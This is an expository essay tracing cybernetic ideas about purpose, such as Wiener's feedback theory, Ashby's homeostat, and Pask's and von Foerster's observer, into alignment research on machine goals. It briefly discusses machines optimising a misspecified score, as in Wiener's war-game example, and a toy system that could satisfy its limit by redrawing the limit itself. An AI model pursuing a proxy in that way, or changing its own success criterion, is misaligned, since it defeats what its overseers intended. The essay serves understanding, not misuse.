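# What second-order cybernetics and enactivism did and did not contribute to thinking about machine goals

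## Background: from cybernetics to enactivism, and how alignment researchers describe goals

Cybernetics is the study of systems in which the effects of one action influence the next, such as engine governors, nervous systems and conversations. It took shape in the 1940s, when mathematicians, engineers and physiologists set out to explain purpose in animals and machines with the same few concepts. Two later schools built on this work. Second-order cyberneticians asked about the observer who decides what a system is for. Enactivists, working in biology and cognitive science, asked whether a living thing has purposes of its own because it keeps itself alive. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, also need an account of what a machine's goals are. They took theirs mainly from decision theory and machine learning.

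### A thermostat, a bacterium and a booking agent

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If it has a goal, the goal is to keep the room at 20 °C, and whoever turned the dial set that goal. The manufacturer had already decided that the device would regulate temperature and not, say, humidity. The thermostat has nothing at stake, because it would be undamaged even if the house were freezing.

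The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient has risen over the last few seconds, so on average it drifts towards food. Nobody set a target for the bacterium, and biologists and philosophers still dispute whether its goal comes from natural selection, from the cell itself, which uses the food to rebuild the parts that do the swimming, or from the biologist who describes the drift as a search.

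A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return trip to Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent's goal may come from more than this request. The company that runs the agent has probably added instructions that the user never sees, and the model's developers had earlier trained it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the agent rejects a 650-euro fare and keeps looking, all three may have contributed. The request applies only to this trip, while the effects of training carry over to the next customer.

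### Feedback and homeostasis, 1943 to 1953

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the first cybernetic account of purpose to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on during the Second World War. The device had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. It never worked well, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between a present state and a target. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A system uses feedback when it compares its results with a target to correct its next action. The field got its name from Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948).

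Homeostasis is the keeping of certain internal variables, such as body temperature or blood sugar, within limits despite disturbance. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926, developing Claude Bernard's nineteenth-century idea of a stable internal environment. Cannon's work reached cybernetics both in print and through Arturo Rosenblueth, the first author of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, Rosenblueth had been Cannon's chief collaborator. The concept seems to have narrowed as cyberneticians adopted it. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024) argues that the usual textbook version of homeostasis does not come from Cannon at all, and that the cyberneticians eclipsed a broader one. The thermostat is therefore a fair illustration of the cyberneticians' concept, but perhaps not of Cannon's.

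Between March 1946 and April 1953, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded ten conferences on these ideas, chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. At the first, Wiener spoke on self-regulating mechanisms and John von Neumann on digital computers. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings, compiled from later histories, shows that the group was less fixed than is often supposed. Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending after 1950. W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist who built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own settings when disturbed, attended only once, in 1952. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) places Ashby there in the 1940s, but the Society lists guests for each meeting and is probably more reliable on this point. By the Society's account, the participants explicitly discussed the role of the observer only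 once, in 1949, but the first five meetings left no published proceedings, so there may have been other discussions.

### Second-order cybernetics and autopoiesis, 1958 to 1980

The observer became a main topic at the University of Illinois, where Heinz von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory in 1958. Von Foerster, a Viennese physicist, had joined the Macy meetings in 1949 and edited their proceedings. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) recalled that Gordon Pask, an English builder of teaching machines, visited regularly and that Ashby was a member of the laboratory. Umpleby, who studied at Illinois, says the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela also visited often, and dates the term "second order cybernetics" to a talk von Foerster gave in 1974.

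Second-order cybernetics includes the observer in what it tries to explain. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. He matched this distinction to one Pask had drawn ten years earlier, between an observer who stipulates the system's purpose and one who stipulates his own. An engineer who explains how a thermostat holds 20 °C is doing the first kind of work, and anyone who also asks why that engineer chose temperature, and for whose benefit, is doing the second.

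Autopoiesis means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components and boundary it needs to keep going. The standard example is a living cell, whose metabolism makes the enzymes and membrane it depends on.

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), whose central essay first appeared in Chile in 1972, Maturana and Varela explained autopoiesis with two contrasts. A car also consists of linked processes, but separate processes in a factory make its parts. A crystal owes its identity to the spatial arrangement of its components, whereas a cell's components are continually replaced. Maturana and Varela therefore distinguished a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the parts that realise those relations at a given time. A cell can replace its molecules and remain a cell. They classed autopoietic systems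 as unusual homeostatic machines that hold their own organisation constant. They also argued that purpose belongs to an observer's description of a machine, living or not, rather than to the machine's make-up.

Some second-generation cyberneticians had worked with the founders as well as taking up their vocabulary. In the late 1950s, Maturana worked on frog vision with McCulloch, the chairman of the Macy conferences. Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970), the essay from which the theory of autopoiesis grew, came out as a research report of von Foerster's laboratory. Von Foerster's 1979 address repeats the essay's maxim that anything said is said by an observer, calling it "Humberto Maturana's Theorem Number One".

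### Artificial life and enactivism, 1974 to the present

Varela's *Autopoiesis* (1974), a paper with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, included a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. It was an early example of what researchers later called artificial life, the attempt to build lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry. The field took its name from a workshop that Christopher Langton organised at Los Alamos in 1987. Varela and Paul Bourgine edited the proceedings of its first European conference, published in 1992. But not all of the field descends from autopoiesis. Much of the work on self-reproducing programs followed von Neumann, and Umpleby complains that complexity researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who study related problems, rarely refer to cybernetics.

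In 1991 Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*, the book that established enactivism, the view that cognition arises in a self-maintaining organism's dealings with its surroundings. Its defenders reject the idea that the mind builds inner copies of a ready-made world. They would say that sugar is food for a bacterium because of what the bacterium does with it.

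Present-day enactivists disagree with *Autopoiesis and Cognition* about whether organisms have purposes, which is the point that matters most here. In 2002 Varela himself, with Andreas Weber, argued that organisms have natural purposes. Many enactivists since then have looked for intrinsic norms, meaning standards of better and worse that come from a system's own organisation and not from a designer or observer. Other researchers share this interest without always calling themselves enactivists. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, by Bich and Arnellos, treats autopoiesis as one member of a wider and still productive family of theories of biological autonomy, all of which characterise living things mainly by how they are organised.

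Umpleby dates the split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, after which people in the two fields had little to do with one another. Pangaro, in the *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics*, adds that AI researchers valued working machines while cyberneticians valued powerful descriptions, and that much modern work on neural networks belongs to the philosophical tradition of AI even though McCulloch and Walter Pitts helped start neural network research. Both men write from the cybernetic side of the split. Still, the two fields plainly use some of the same words differently. Maturana and Varela call a system autonomous when it subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organisation, whereas an engineer who calls the booking agent autonomous means that it can run for a while without supervision.

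### The agent as a maximiser

The usual description of a goal in alignment research begins with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. An agent cannot choose outcomes directly. It chooses actions, and each action makes some outcomes more probable than others. The ideal agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

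Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Say the booking agent can choose a direct flight, which is certain to go as planned and has utility 10, or a cheaper route with a tight connection, which has utility 14 if the traveller makes the connection and 2 if not. If the chance of making it is 60 per cent, the cheaper route has an expected utility of 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, so the agent books the direct flight. At 70 per cent, the expected utility rises to 10.4 and the agent books the cheaper route. The agent's behaviour changes without any change in its goal, because the formula represents its beliefs, $P$, separately from its goal, $U$.

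Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for this picture in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet four conditions: it ranks every pair of gambles, its rankings never form a circle, it treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change their order. The theorem does not explain how the agent came by these preferences. Alignment researchers commonly look outside the agent for its utility function, which a designer writes down or the machine tries to learn from people. Much of the field's early worry was that an agent would maximise the wrong function very well.

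Cyberneticians had heard this account of choice at the 1951 Macy conference, where the statistician Leonard Savage presented a decision theory based on a measurable utility. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, McCulloch objected that real decisions do not usually reduce to any such one-dimensional scale.

Reward is the version of utility that machine-learning researchers use for a series of choices. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, an agent acts, its situation changes, and a reward function returns a number; then the cycle repeats. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of these numbers, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

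$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Even the thermostat fits if the reward at each moment is minus the distance between the room's temperature and 20 °C, because the best policy is then to hold the room at 20 °C. But the thermostat doesn't compute expectations. Calling it a maximiser describes what it does without showing that it contains a utility function.

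Engineers produce such behaviour by training a neural network, a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They choose an objective function, the quantity that training should increase or reduce, then run the network on examples and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. For a language model, the first objective is to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which each reward makes the behaviour that earned it slightly more likely. People compare the model's answers, a second network is trained to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as rewards. For a programming task, the reward can come from an automatic test of the code instead.

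Usually, the weights then stay fixed and the agent receives no reward while it books the flight. The reward function was part of the training procedure, and the customer uses the network that training produced. Someone who knows the reward function therefore still can't be certain what the network pursues, or whether "maximiser" describes it well.

### Origin, persistence and influence

Where a goal comes from and whether it lasts are separate matters. A thermostat's target comes entirely from outside but can stay at 20 °C for years if nobody touches the dial. A person can make a New Year's resolution unprompted and drop it by February. Goal stability means that a system keeps pursuing the same thing while it learns, while others modify it or while it changes itself. Even a sound argument that living things generate their own purposes does not show that those purposes are stable, or that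 a goal given to a machine from outside will be easily lost.

Whether one field influenced another is a historical question that shared words or similar ideas cannot settle. The two fields may have borrowed from each other, drawn on a common source or reached the same idea independently. To tell these apart, historians need citations, joint papers and records of people who moved between laboratories. For instance, training on people's comparisons is called "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but the word "feedback" alone is not evidence that anyone who developed the method was drawing on Wiener.

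## Goals as feedback: Wiener's purposeful machines and Ashby's homeostat

Engineers in the 1940s often used "feedback" to mean any return of part of a device's output to its input, as when an amplifier adds some of its output to the incoming signal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow kept to the narrower sense of correction towards a target and built a general theory of purpose on it. Ashby's homeostat had a further loop that changed the machine's way of responding whenever the current one failed.

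### Purpose without looking inside

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour without examining the internal workings of the thing that behaves. They considered only what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, so one scheme could cover both a torpedo and a cat. The scheme consists of four questions in sequence, and only behaviour that gets a "yes" moves on to the next question.

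| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a running animal | Passive: a thrown stone |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a snake striking at a frog | Not purposeful: a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the movement on the way? | Feedback: a target-seeking torpedo | No feedback: a frog striking at a fly |
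| Does the movement anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a stimulus |

Many scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word but used it only for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. A homing torpedo responds to signals that reach it now, so the future collision does not have to cause anything. They called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking a target is part of how it works. They did not think that every machine has purposes. A clock's movement, for example, has no final condition to reach, even though the clock's designer has a purpose.

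A frog's strike at a fly seems to contradict the claim in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, since the strike is over before new signals from the eye could reach the muscles. Nahas's doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, *Organisms as Agents* (2025), attributes the confusion to a shift in what "feedback" covers. The signal from the fly starts the frog's strike, whereas a torpedo is steered by continuing signals from the ship it is chasing.

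The best evidence for the theory came from medicine. When a machine steering towards a moving light overshoots, the error signal turns it back, but if each correction overshoots by more than the last, the swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether. Wiener asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients moved like this, and Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum. Patients with the condition can sit still without trouble, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Although this was only an analogy, it led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

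The theory is weaker at explaining where a goal comes from. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted that this was vague. They defended the concept with the example of voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects the purpose and the muscles follow, so they said the purpose is a physiological fact. But nothing comparable happened inside the torpedo. Nahas objects that an artefact has a purpose only because somebody made it or uses it, and that the cyberneticians left this person out. On this view, they explained how a torpedo reaches a ship, but not why sinking ships should count as the torpedo's goal.

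### Taylor's objections and the marble in the bowl

Philosophers soon complained that the definitions were too broad. Richard Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that, under the 1943 definition of behaviour, even an object at rest is behaving if the things around it move. The 1943 paper defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else. It did not define "correlation", so Taylor took the word to mean some mutual relation. On that reading, a car with a jammed accelerator attains a goal when it comes to rest against a wall.

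The account also has trouble with goals that do not exist. A prospector who digs for gold in a hill that contains none has a purpose, yet there is no gold to send out signals or be reached. A thermostat avoids this problem because its goal is a temperature, and it can compare the room with 20 °C even if the room never gets that warm. But it can do so only because a setting inside the device stands for the target, and the behaviouristic method did not cover the inside of the device.

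In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They then widened their definition and, according to Nahas, accepted some passive behaviour as purposeful, including the movement of a compass needle and of a weighted roulette wheel. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they also imagined a car chasing a man, driven either by a person or by automatic controls. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only living things can chase, but it does not help with the prospector, and including the compass needle makes the complaint about breadth harder to answer. *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's paper, the reply and a rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. In the rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, though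 not the fundamental ones.

Later theorists tried to make the definition stricter by requiring that a goal-directed system be able to reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and make up for disturbances along the way. The kidneys and muscles, which keep the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, meet this definition. So does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction, although hardly anyone would say it is trying to get there.

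In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines the philosopher Ernest Nagel's attempts to define goal-directed systems in a way that excludes a marble rolling back to the centre of a bowl. One attempt requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature satisfies this and has no goal. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't solve the problem, because a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has both. Nagel's last proposal was that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and correction, as an engine governor does only while it is connected to the engine. But the marble also returns to the centre only while the bowl is intact, so its behaviour depends on the system's structure too.

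Another solution is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. Bedau finds this implausible, because undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and a person who cared where the marble ended up would give it one. Bedau concludes that the mistake is trying to define goals in purely descriptive terms, without reference to value. An engineer designing a thermostat can ignore this problem, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a machine has goals of its own, because error correction alone doesn't distinguish such a machine from a marble.

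### The purpose put into the machine

By 1960 some machines could learn. A checkers program scored moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took this to refute the comfortable belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them.

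Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because they could not use real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. In a milder example, a bottle factory's program maximises output, and the owner goes bankrupt because nobody stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

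The war game can go wrong even when the machine works properly. By the 1943 account, the machine is a good example of purpose because it keeps reducing the distance between the score and a winning score. Things go wrong because the score is a poor substitute for what people wanted, and because people cannot step in fast enough. Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

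The people in charge of a machine need feedback too. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they no longer sense where their limbs are. An operator with a working off switch is in the same situation if the machine acts faster than the operator can follow, or if nobody understands the purpose of its actions. Wiener did not expect obedience to solve the problem either. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience.

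This essay is the clearest link between cybernetics and alignment research. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine to criticise what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He also calls this difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives the machines a reason to accept correction.

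Russell took the warning from Wiener but drew the remedy largely from decision theory, with its language of preferences, probabilities and expected value. Wiener had shown little enthusiasm for that approach. In the 1960 essay he wrote that von Neumann's theory of games is not very closely related to how game-playing machines work, and that good commanders exploit the known weaknesses of an actual opponent instead of assuming a perfect one.

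It is also unclear how widely the essay was known among the people who first worked on alignment. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion took place, notes the essay's strong overlap with the forum's own themes. The post reads as though its writer had newly come across a forerunner, though a single post is weak evidence.

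### How the homeostat worked

Wiener's torpedo has a fixed way of correcting its errors. Ashby wanted to explain how an animal acquires a new way of correcting errors. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or stalk it. Later, the same kitten sits at a comfortable distance. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of machine could improve like this without anyone adjusting it, and described one he had built.

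The homeostat had four identical units, which worked as follows:

1. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet on top. The angle between the magnet and its central position was the variable that mattered.
2. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. From this voltage the unit produced a current roughly proportional to the angle.
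3. Each unit sent its current to the other three and back to itself. The incoming currents ran through coils that pushed the magnet one way or the other. On the way to each coil, one control set the current's direction and another its strength.
4. The units now formed a fast feedback loop. The currents moved the magnets, and this changed the currents. With suitable settings, all four magnets returned to the centre and resisted attempts to displace them. With unsuitable ones, they swung away faster and faster.
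5. A slower loop changed the settings. When a magnet had swung about 45° from the centre, it closed a relay, and a rotary switch moved to its next position, which gave that unit's connections new values. The switch kept moving at regular intervals until the magnet came back.

Each of the four units had four inputs with two controls apiece, making 32 controls in all. An operator could set them by hand or let the rotary switches set them. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, whose electrical values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The switches therefore had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. Because some values were repeated, not every combination produced a different kind of behaviour.

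Ashby called a variable "essential" if it must stay within limits for the system to survive, as an animal's body temperature must. A system is ultrastable if it changes its own settings whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops changing them when the variable returns. Ashby added that in an animal the change must come before the variable reaches a fatal level. The homeostat could not die, but its magnets' angles served as its essential variables.

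### What the demonstrations showed

The simplest demonstration used a single unit connected to itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it came back. Then he reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet further out. The magnet swung past the limit, the rotary switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring it back. After another reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

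Using two units, Ashby showed that the machine could compensate for damage to one connection by changing another. He set the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand and let a rotary switch set the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. When he reversed the first connection, both magnets kept moving away from balance until the switch reversed the second connection, which restored the balance.

Ashby also tried a disturbance he had not thought of when he designed the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre, so they could only move together. The system became unstable, the switches moved, and it settled down again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more. The new settings had depended on the fibre, although no part of the machine had been designed to detect one.

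An ordinary autopilot makes the difference clear. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it answers every small roll by rolling the plane further, and continues until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would make the same mistake at first. But once the roll passed its limit, the settings would start to change, and they would go on changing until one of them levelled the plane. (Ashby does not discuss what the passengers would make of this.)

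The method saves the designer a lot of work. Ashby reckoned that stabilising an ordinary system with a thousand variables means adjusting at least a thousand settings correctly, whereas an ultrastable one needs a specification of only about six items. But the ultrastable system can take a long time to find settings that work. If only one combination of 20 on-off switches works, trying all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations at one per second could take twelve days. With 30 switches it could take 34 years. Ashby knew about this problem and spent much of the book's second half on systems whose parts can adapt separately.

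### A small ultrastable system

One variable is enough to show the mechanism. At each step, the system multiplies a number $x$ by a factor $k$:

$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t$$

The designer sets the limit at 10 in either direction. Whenever a step leaves $x$ beyond the limit, the system draws a new $k$ at random. Suppose it starts with $x = 4$ and $k = 1.5$.

| Value of $k$ | Successive values of $x$ | What happens |
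|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 9, 13.5 | $x$ crosses the limit, so the system draws a new $k$ |
| −1.2 | −16.2 | $x$ is still beyond the limit, so the system draws again |
| 0.5 | −8.1, −4.05, … | $x$ is back within the limit and shrinks towards zero |

The fast loop multiplies $x$ by $k$, and the slow loop redraws $k$. The system stopped redrawing at 0.5 because that value kept $x$ in bounds. No one specified 0.5, and the system did not calculate that it would work. Any $k$ between −1 and 1 makes $x$ shrink, so if the system draws from the range −2 to 2, about half of all draws would work in the long run.

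The system can still reject a good value of $k$. If it had drawn 0.9 when $x$ was −16.2, the next $x$ would have been −14.58 and it would have drawn again, although five steps with 0.9 would have brought $x$ inside the limit. It can also keep a value an engineer would dislike. With $x$ at 9 and $k$ at −1, $x$ swings between 9 and −9 forever and never triggers a change. Ashby acknowledged that one could devise odd cases like this for his own machine. So the system's goal, if it has one, is to keep $x$ within 10 of zero, and settling at zero is a common side effect.

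If the designer instead wants $x$ to stay between 40 and 60, the same rule is almost useless, because any $k$ that makes $x$ grow eventually takes it above 60, and any $k$ that makes it shrink eventually takes it below 40. Only a $k$ of exactly 1 would work, and only if $x$ was already in the band. The system would keep drawing new values indefinitely. Ultrastability works only if a suitable setting exists and the system can reach it. Ashby sometimes made bolder general claims. The online notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quote a summary in which he wrote that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards equilibrium. The notes add the correction that some chaotic systems never settle.

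### Where the limits come from

The designer chose 10, and neither loop can change it. Likewise, the homeostat's switches could alter how the magnets affected one another, but not the angle at which the relay closed, because Ashby had fixed that when he built it. Its goal was very stable in this respect because the part that adapted could not change the part that defined success.

The small system could easily lose this stability if it could redraw its limit as well as $k$. At $x = 13.5$, a new limit of 100 would stop the redrawing just as well as a better $k$ would, at least until $x$ passed 100. So even in a system this simple, whether a goal lasts depends partly on what the system can change about itself.

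Ashby thought that living things adapt the way the homeostat does, and one of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. The biologist Herbert Jennings had directed a stream of carmine grains at one. It carried on feeding at first, then bent to one side, briefly reversed the current that brings it food, and contracted into its tube. When the grains kept coming, it broke loose and swam away. Ashby read this as an ultrastable system trying one response after another until the irritation stopped.

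The comparison between *Stentor* and the homeostat is good up to a point. *Stentor* usually goes through its responses in the same order, starting with bending, which takes little effort, and ending with the one that makes it abandon its home. This order looks more like a product of evolution than like settings from a table of random numbers. Ashby also had to assume that *Stentor* contains something equivalent to the homeostat's switches. More importantly here, he took its normal physiological limits as given. His theory could explain how an animal comes to act so as to stay within those limits, but not why those limits rather than others should matter to it.

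In a machine, somebody has to choose the limits, and they can apply to almost anything the machine can register. Ashby imagined a mobile homeostat with its critical states set so that it would seek out bright light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) tried out the idea in a robot. With different critical states, the same machine would avoid light. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Homeostat* rightly claims only that one may interpret the values the machine maintains as its goal.

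### No organisation is good in itself

Ashby made a more general point in *Design for a Brain* with the example of an engine driver who closes the throttle at a red light by bending an elbow. If the driver moves to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens the throttle. We therefore can't tell whether the nerve signals that bend the elbow are correct until we know how they relate to everything else. There the point concerned the parts of a nervous system, but in "Principles of the Self-Organizing System" (1962) Ashby extended it to whole systems. He argued that no organisation is good in itself, because one that is good in one environment, or by one criterion, may be bad in another.

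This sounds like what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, now familiar in alignment research. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), he argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is true, we can't count on a machine's goals improving as it becomes more capable.

Ashby's claim, however, is about how people judge an organisation, while Bostrom's is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. If every sufficiently intelligent machine came to care about fairness, Bostrom would be wrong, but Ashby could still say that a machine's organisation was good only by some criterion and in some environment. The homeostat fits the orthogonality thesis in a small way, since its designer could have set the limit anywhere without making the machine better or worse at adapting. But it only moved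 through a list of settings, so it is weak evidence about machines that can reason about their own goals. The resemblance also doesn't show that Bostrom got the idea from Ashby. Bostrom discusses the thesis in relation to David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act.

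## Second-order cybernetics: the observer who assigns the goal

If an organisation is good only by some criterion, somebody has to choose the criterion. Similarly, the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour did not specify who does the interpreting. Second-order cyberneticians included this interpreter in what they studied. A naval officer might say that a homing torpedo's purpose is to sink ships, while an engineer testing its steering might say it is to follow a sound. Both describe the same movements, and each chooses the description that suits their work.

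### Purpose as a relation

In a 1971 lecture, von Foerster (2003) contrasted "spinach is green," which is about spinach, with "spinach is good," which is about a relation between the chemistry of spinach and the person tasting it, although the grammar hides this. Second-order cyberneticians treat "the torpedo's purpose is to sink ships" like "spinach is good," as a sentence about a relation between the torpedo and an observer. Maturana and Varela similarly assigned the purposes of living things to an observer's description.

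The maxim that anything said is said by an observer can't establish this on its own, because an observer also says that the torpedo weighs a tonne, and its weight doesn't depend on who weighs it. Purpose does seem different, since the officer and the engineer can name different purposes without either being mistaken. But von Foerster blurred this contrast when he said in another lecture that there is no colour "out there", only electromagnetic waves. If he is right, a property can need an observer without being arbitrary, because people largely agree about which things are green and can be wrong about it.

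Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, also asked what people gain by talking about purposes. Nobody ties their shoelaces exactly the same way twice, yet the laces end up tied. A physicist could not compute the path of the fingers from the position of the untied laces, but anyone who knows what the person intends can predict the result. The concept of purpose therefore saves a great deal of explanation. He added that its ugly side is that people use ends to justify means.

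### Pask: goals settled in conversation

Gordon Pask had already distinguished two kinds of purpose in "The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences" (1969). The purpose of a system is the goal it works towards, while the purpose for a system is the one its designer or user has in mind. He called a system taciturn if an observer has to discover or assert its goal, as with a thermostat. He called a system language-oriented if people can ask it to adopt a goal and it can describe its goals in the same language. The booking agent is language-oriented, but when it reports that it is looking for the cheapest fare, somebody still has to interpret that report, and it may be false.

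Pask also allowed for goals that nobody has fully specified at the start. A traveller who asks for "a few days somewhere warm" has not given the agent a target to compare its results with. The agent suggests Lisbon in March, the traveller rules out stopovers, and after a few more exchanges they arrive at a definite request that neither began with. In the 1950s Pask had built Musicolour, a machine that turned a musician's playing into coloured light. It responded less and less to a repeated pattern, which prompted the musician to try something else. Nobody had decided beforehand what a good performance would be. In Russell's proposal for AI, by contrast, the human preferences already exist.

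The same 1969 paper seems to be the source of the idea that an observer may stipulate his own purpose, though the labels "first-order" and "second-order stipulation" in von Foerster's 1979 address look like his addition. According to Scott (2021), in *Second-order cybernetics*, von Foerster first distinguished first-order from second-order cybernetics in 1974. The phrase "cybernetics of cybernetics" is older, and came from the title of an address by the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Von Foerster recalled that he made up the title because he could not reach Mead to ask for one. According to Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, he also briefed Mead for the address.

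Von Foerster drew a political conclusion from Pask's distinction. He said that if people do not stipulate their own purposes, somebody else will do it for them, and people can then say that they were only obeying orders.

### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster called a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its current internal state, which each input can change. Both kinds of machine are deterministic.

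A small example shows how fast the possibilities multiply. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp that is either on or off after each press. There are four trivial machines of this kind: the lamp is always off, always on, on only after A, or on only after B. Now give the machine two internal states. Its output rule must say whether the lamp is on for each of the four combinations of button and state, which allows 2⁴ = 16 rules. Its state rule must name the next state for each of the same four combinations, which allows another 16. Together they make

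$$2^{4} \times 2^{4} = 256$$

possible machines. Not all of them would look different to someone pressing the buttons. If every machine starts in state 1, then 112 of them behave exactly like one of the four trivial machines, either because both states give the same responses or because no press ever leads to state 2. The other 144 all behave differently from one another. (A table in von Foerster's book also contains the number 256, but there it counts only the output rules, for a machine with four states.)

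The lamp can easily mislead an observer. In one trivial machine, it is on only after someone presses B. One non-trivial machine works the same way in state 1, but pressing B moves it to state 2, where the lamp stays on whatever anyone presses.

| Button pressed | A | A | A | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial machine | off | off | off | on | off |
| Non-trivial machine | off | off | off | on | on |

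After four presses, an observer cannot tell which of the two machines it is. After the fifth, the observer can tell them apart, but cannot tell the non-trivial machine from others that would have given the same five results.

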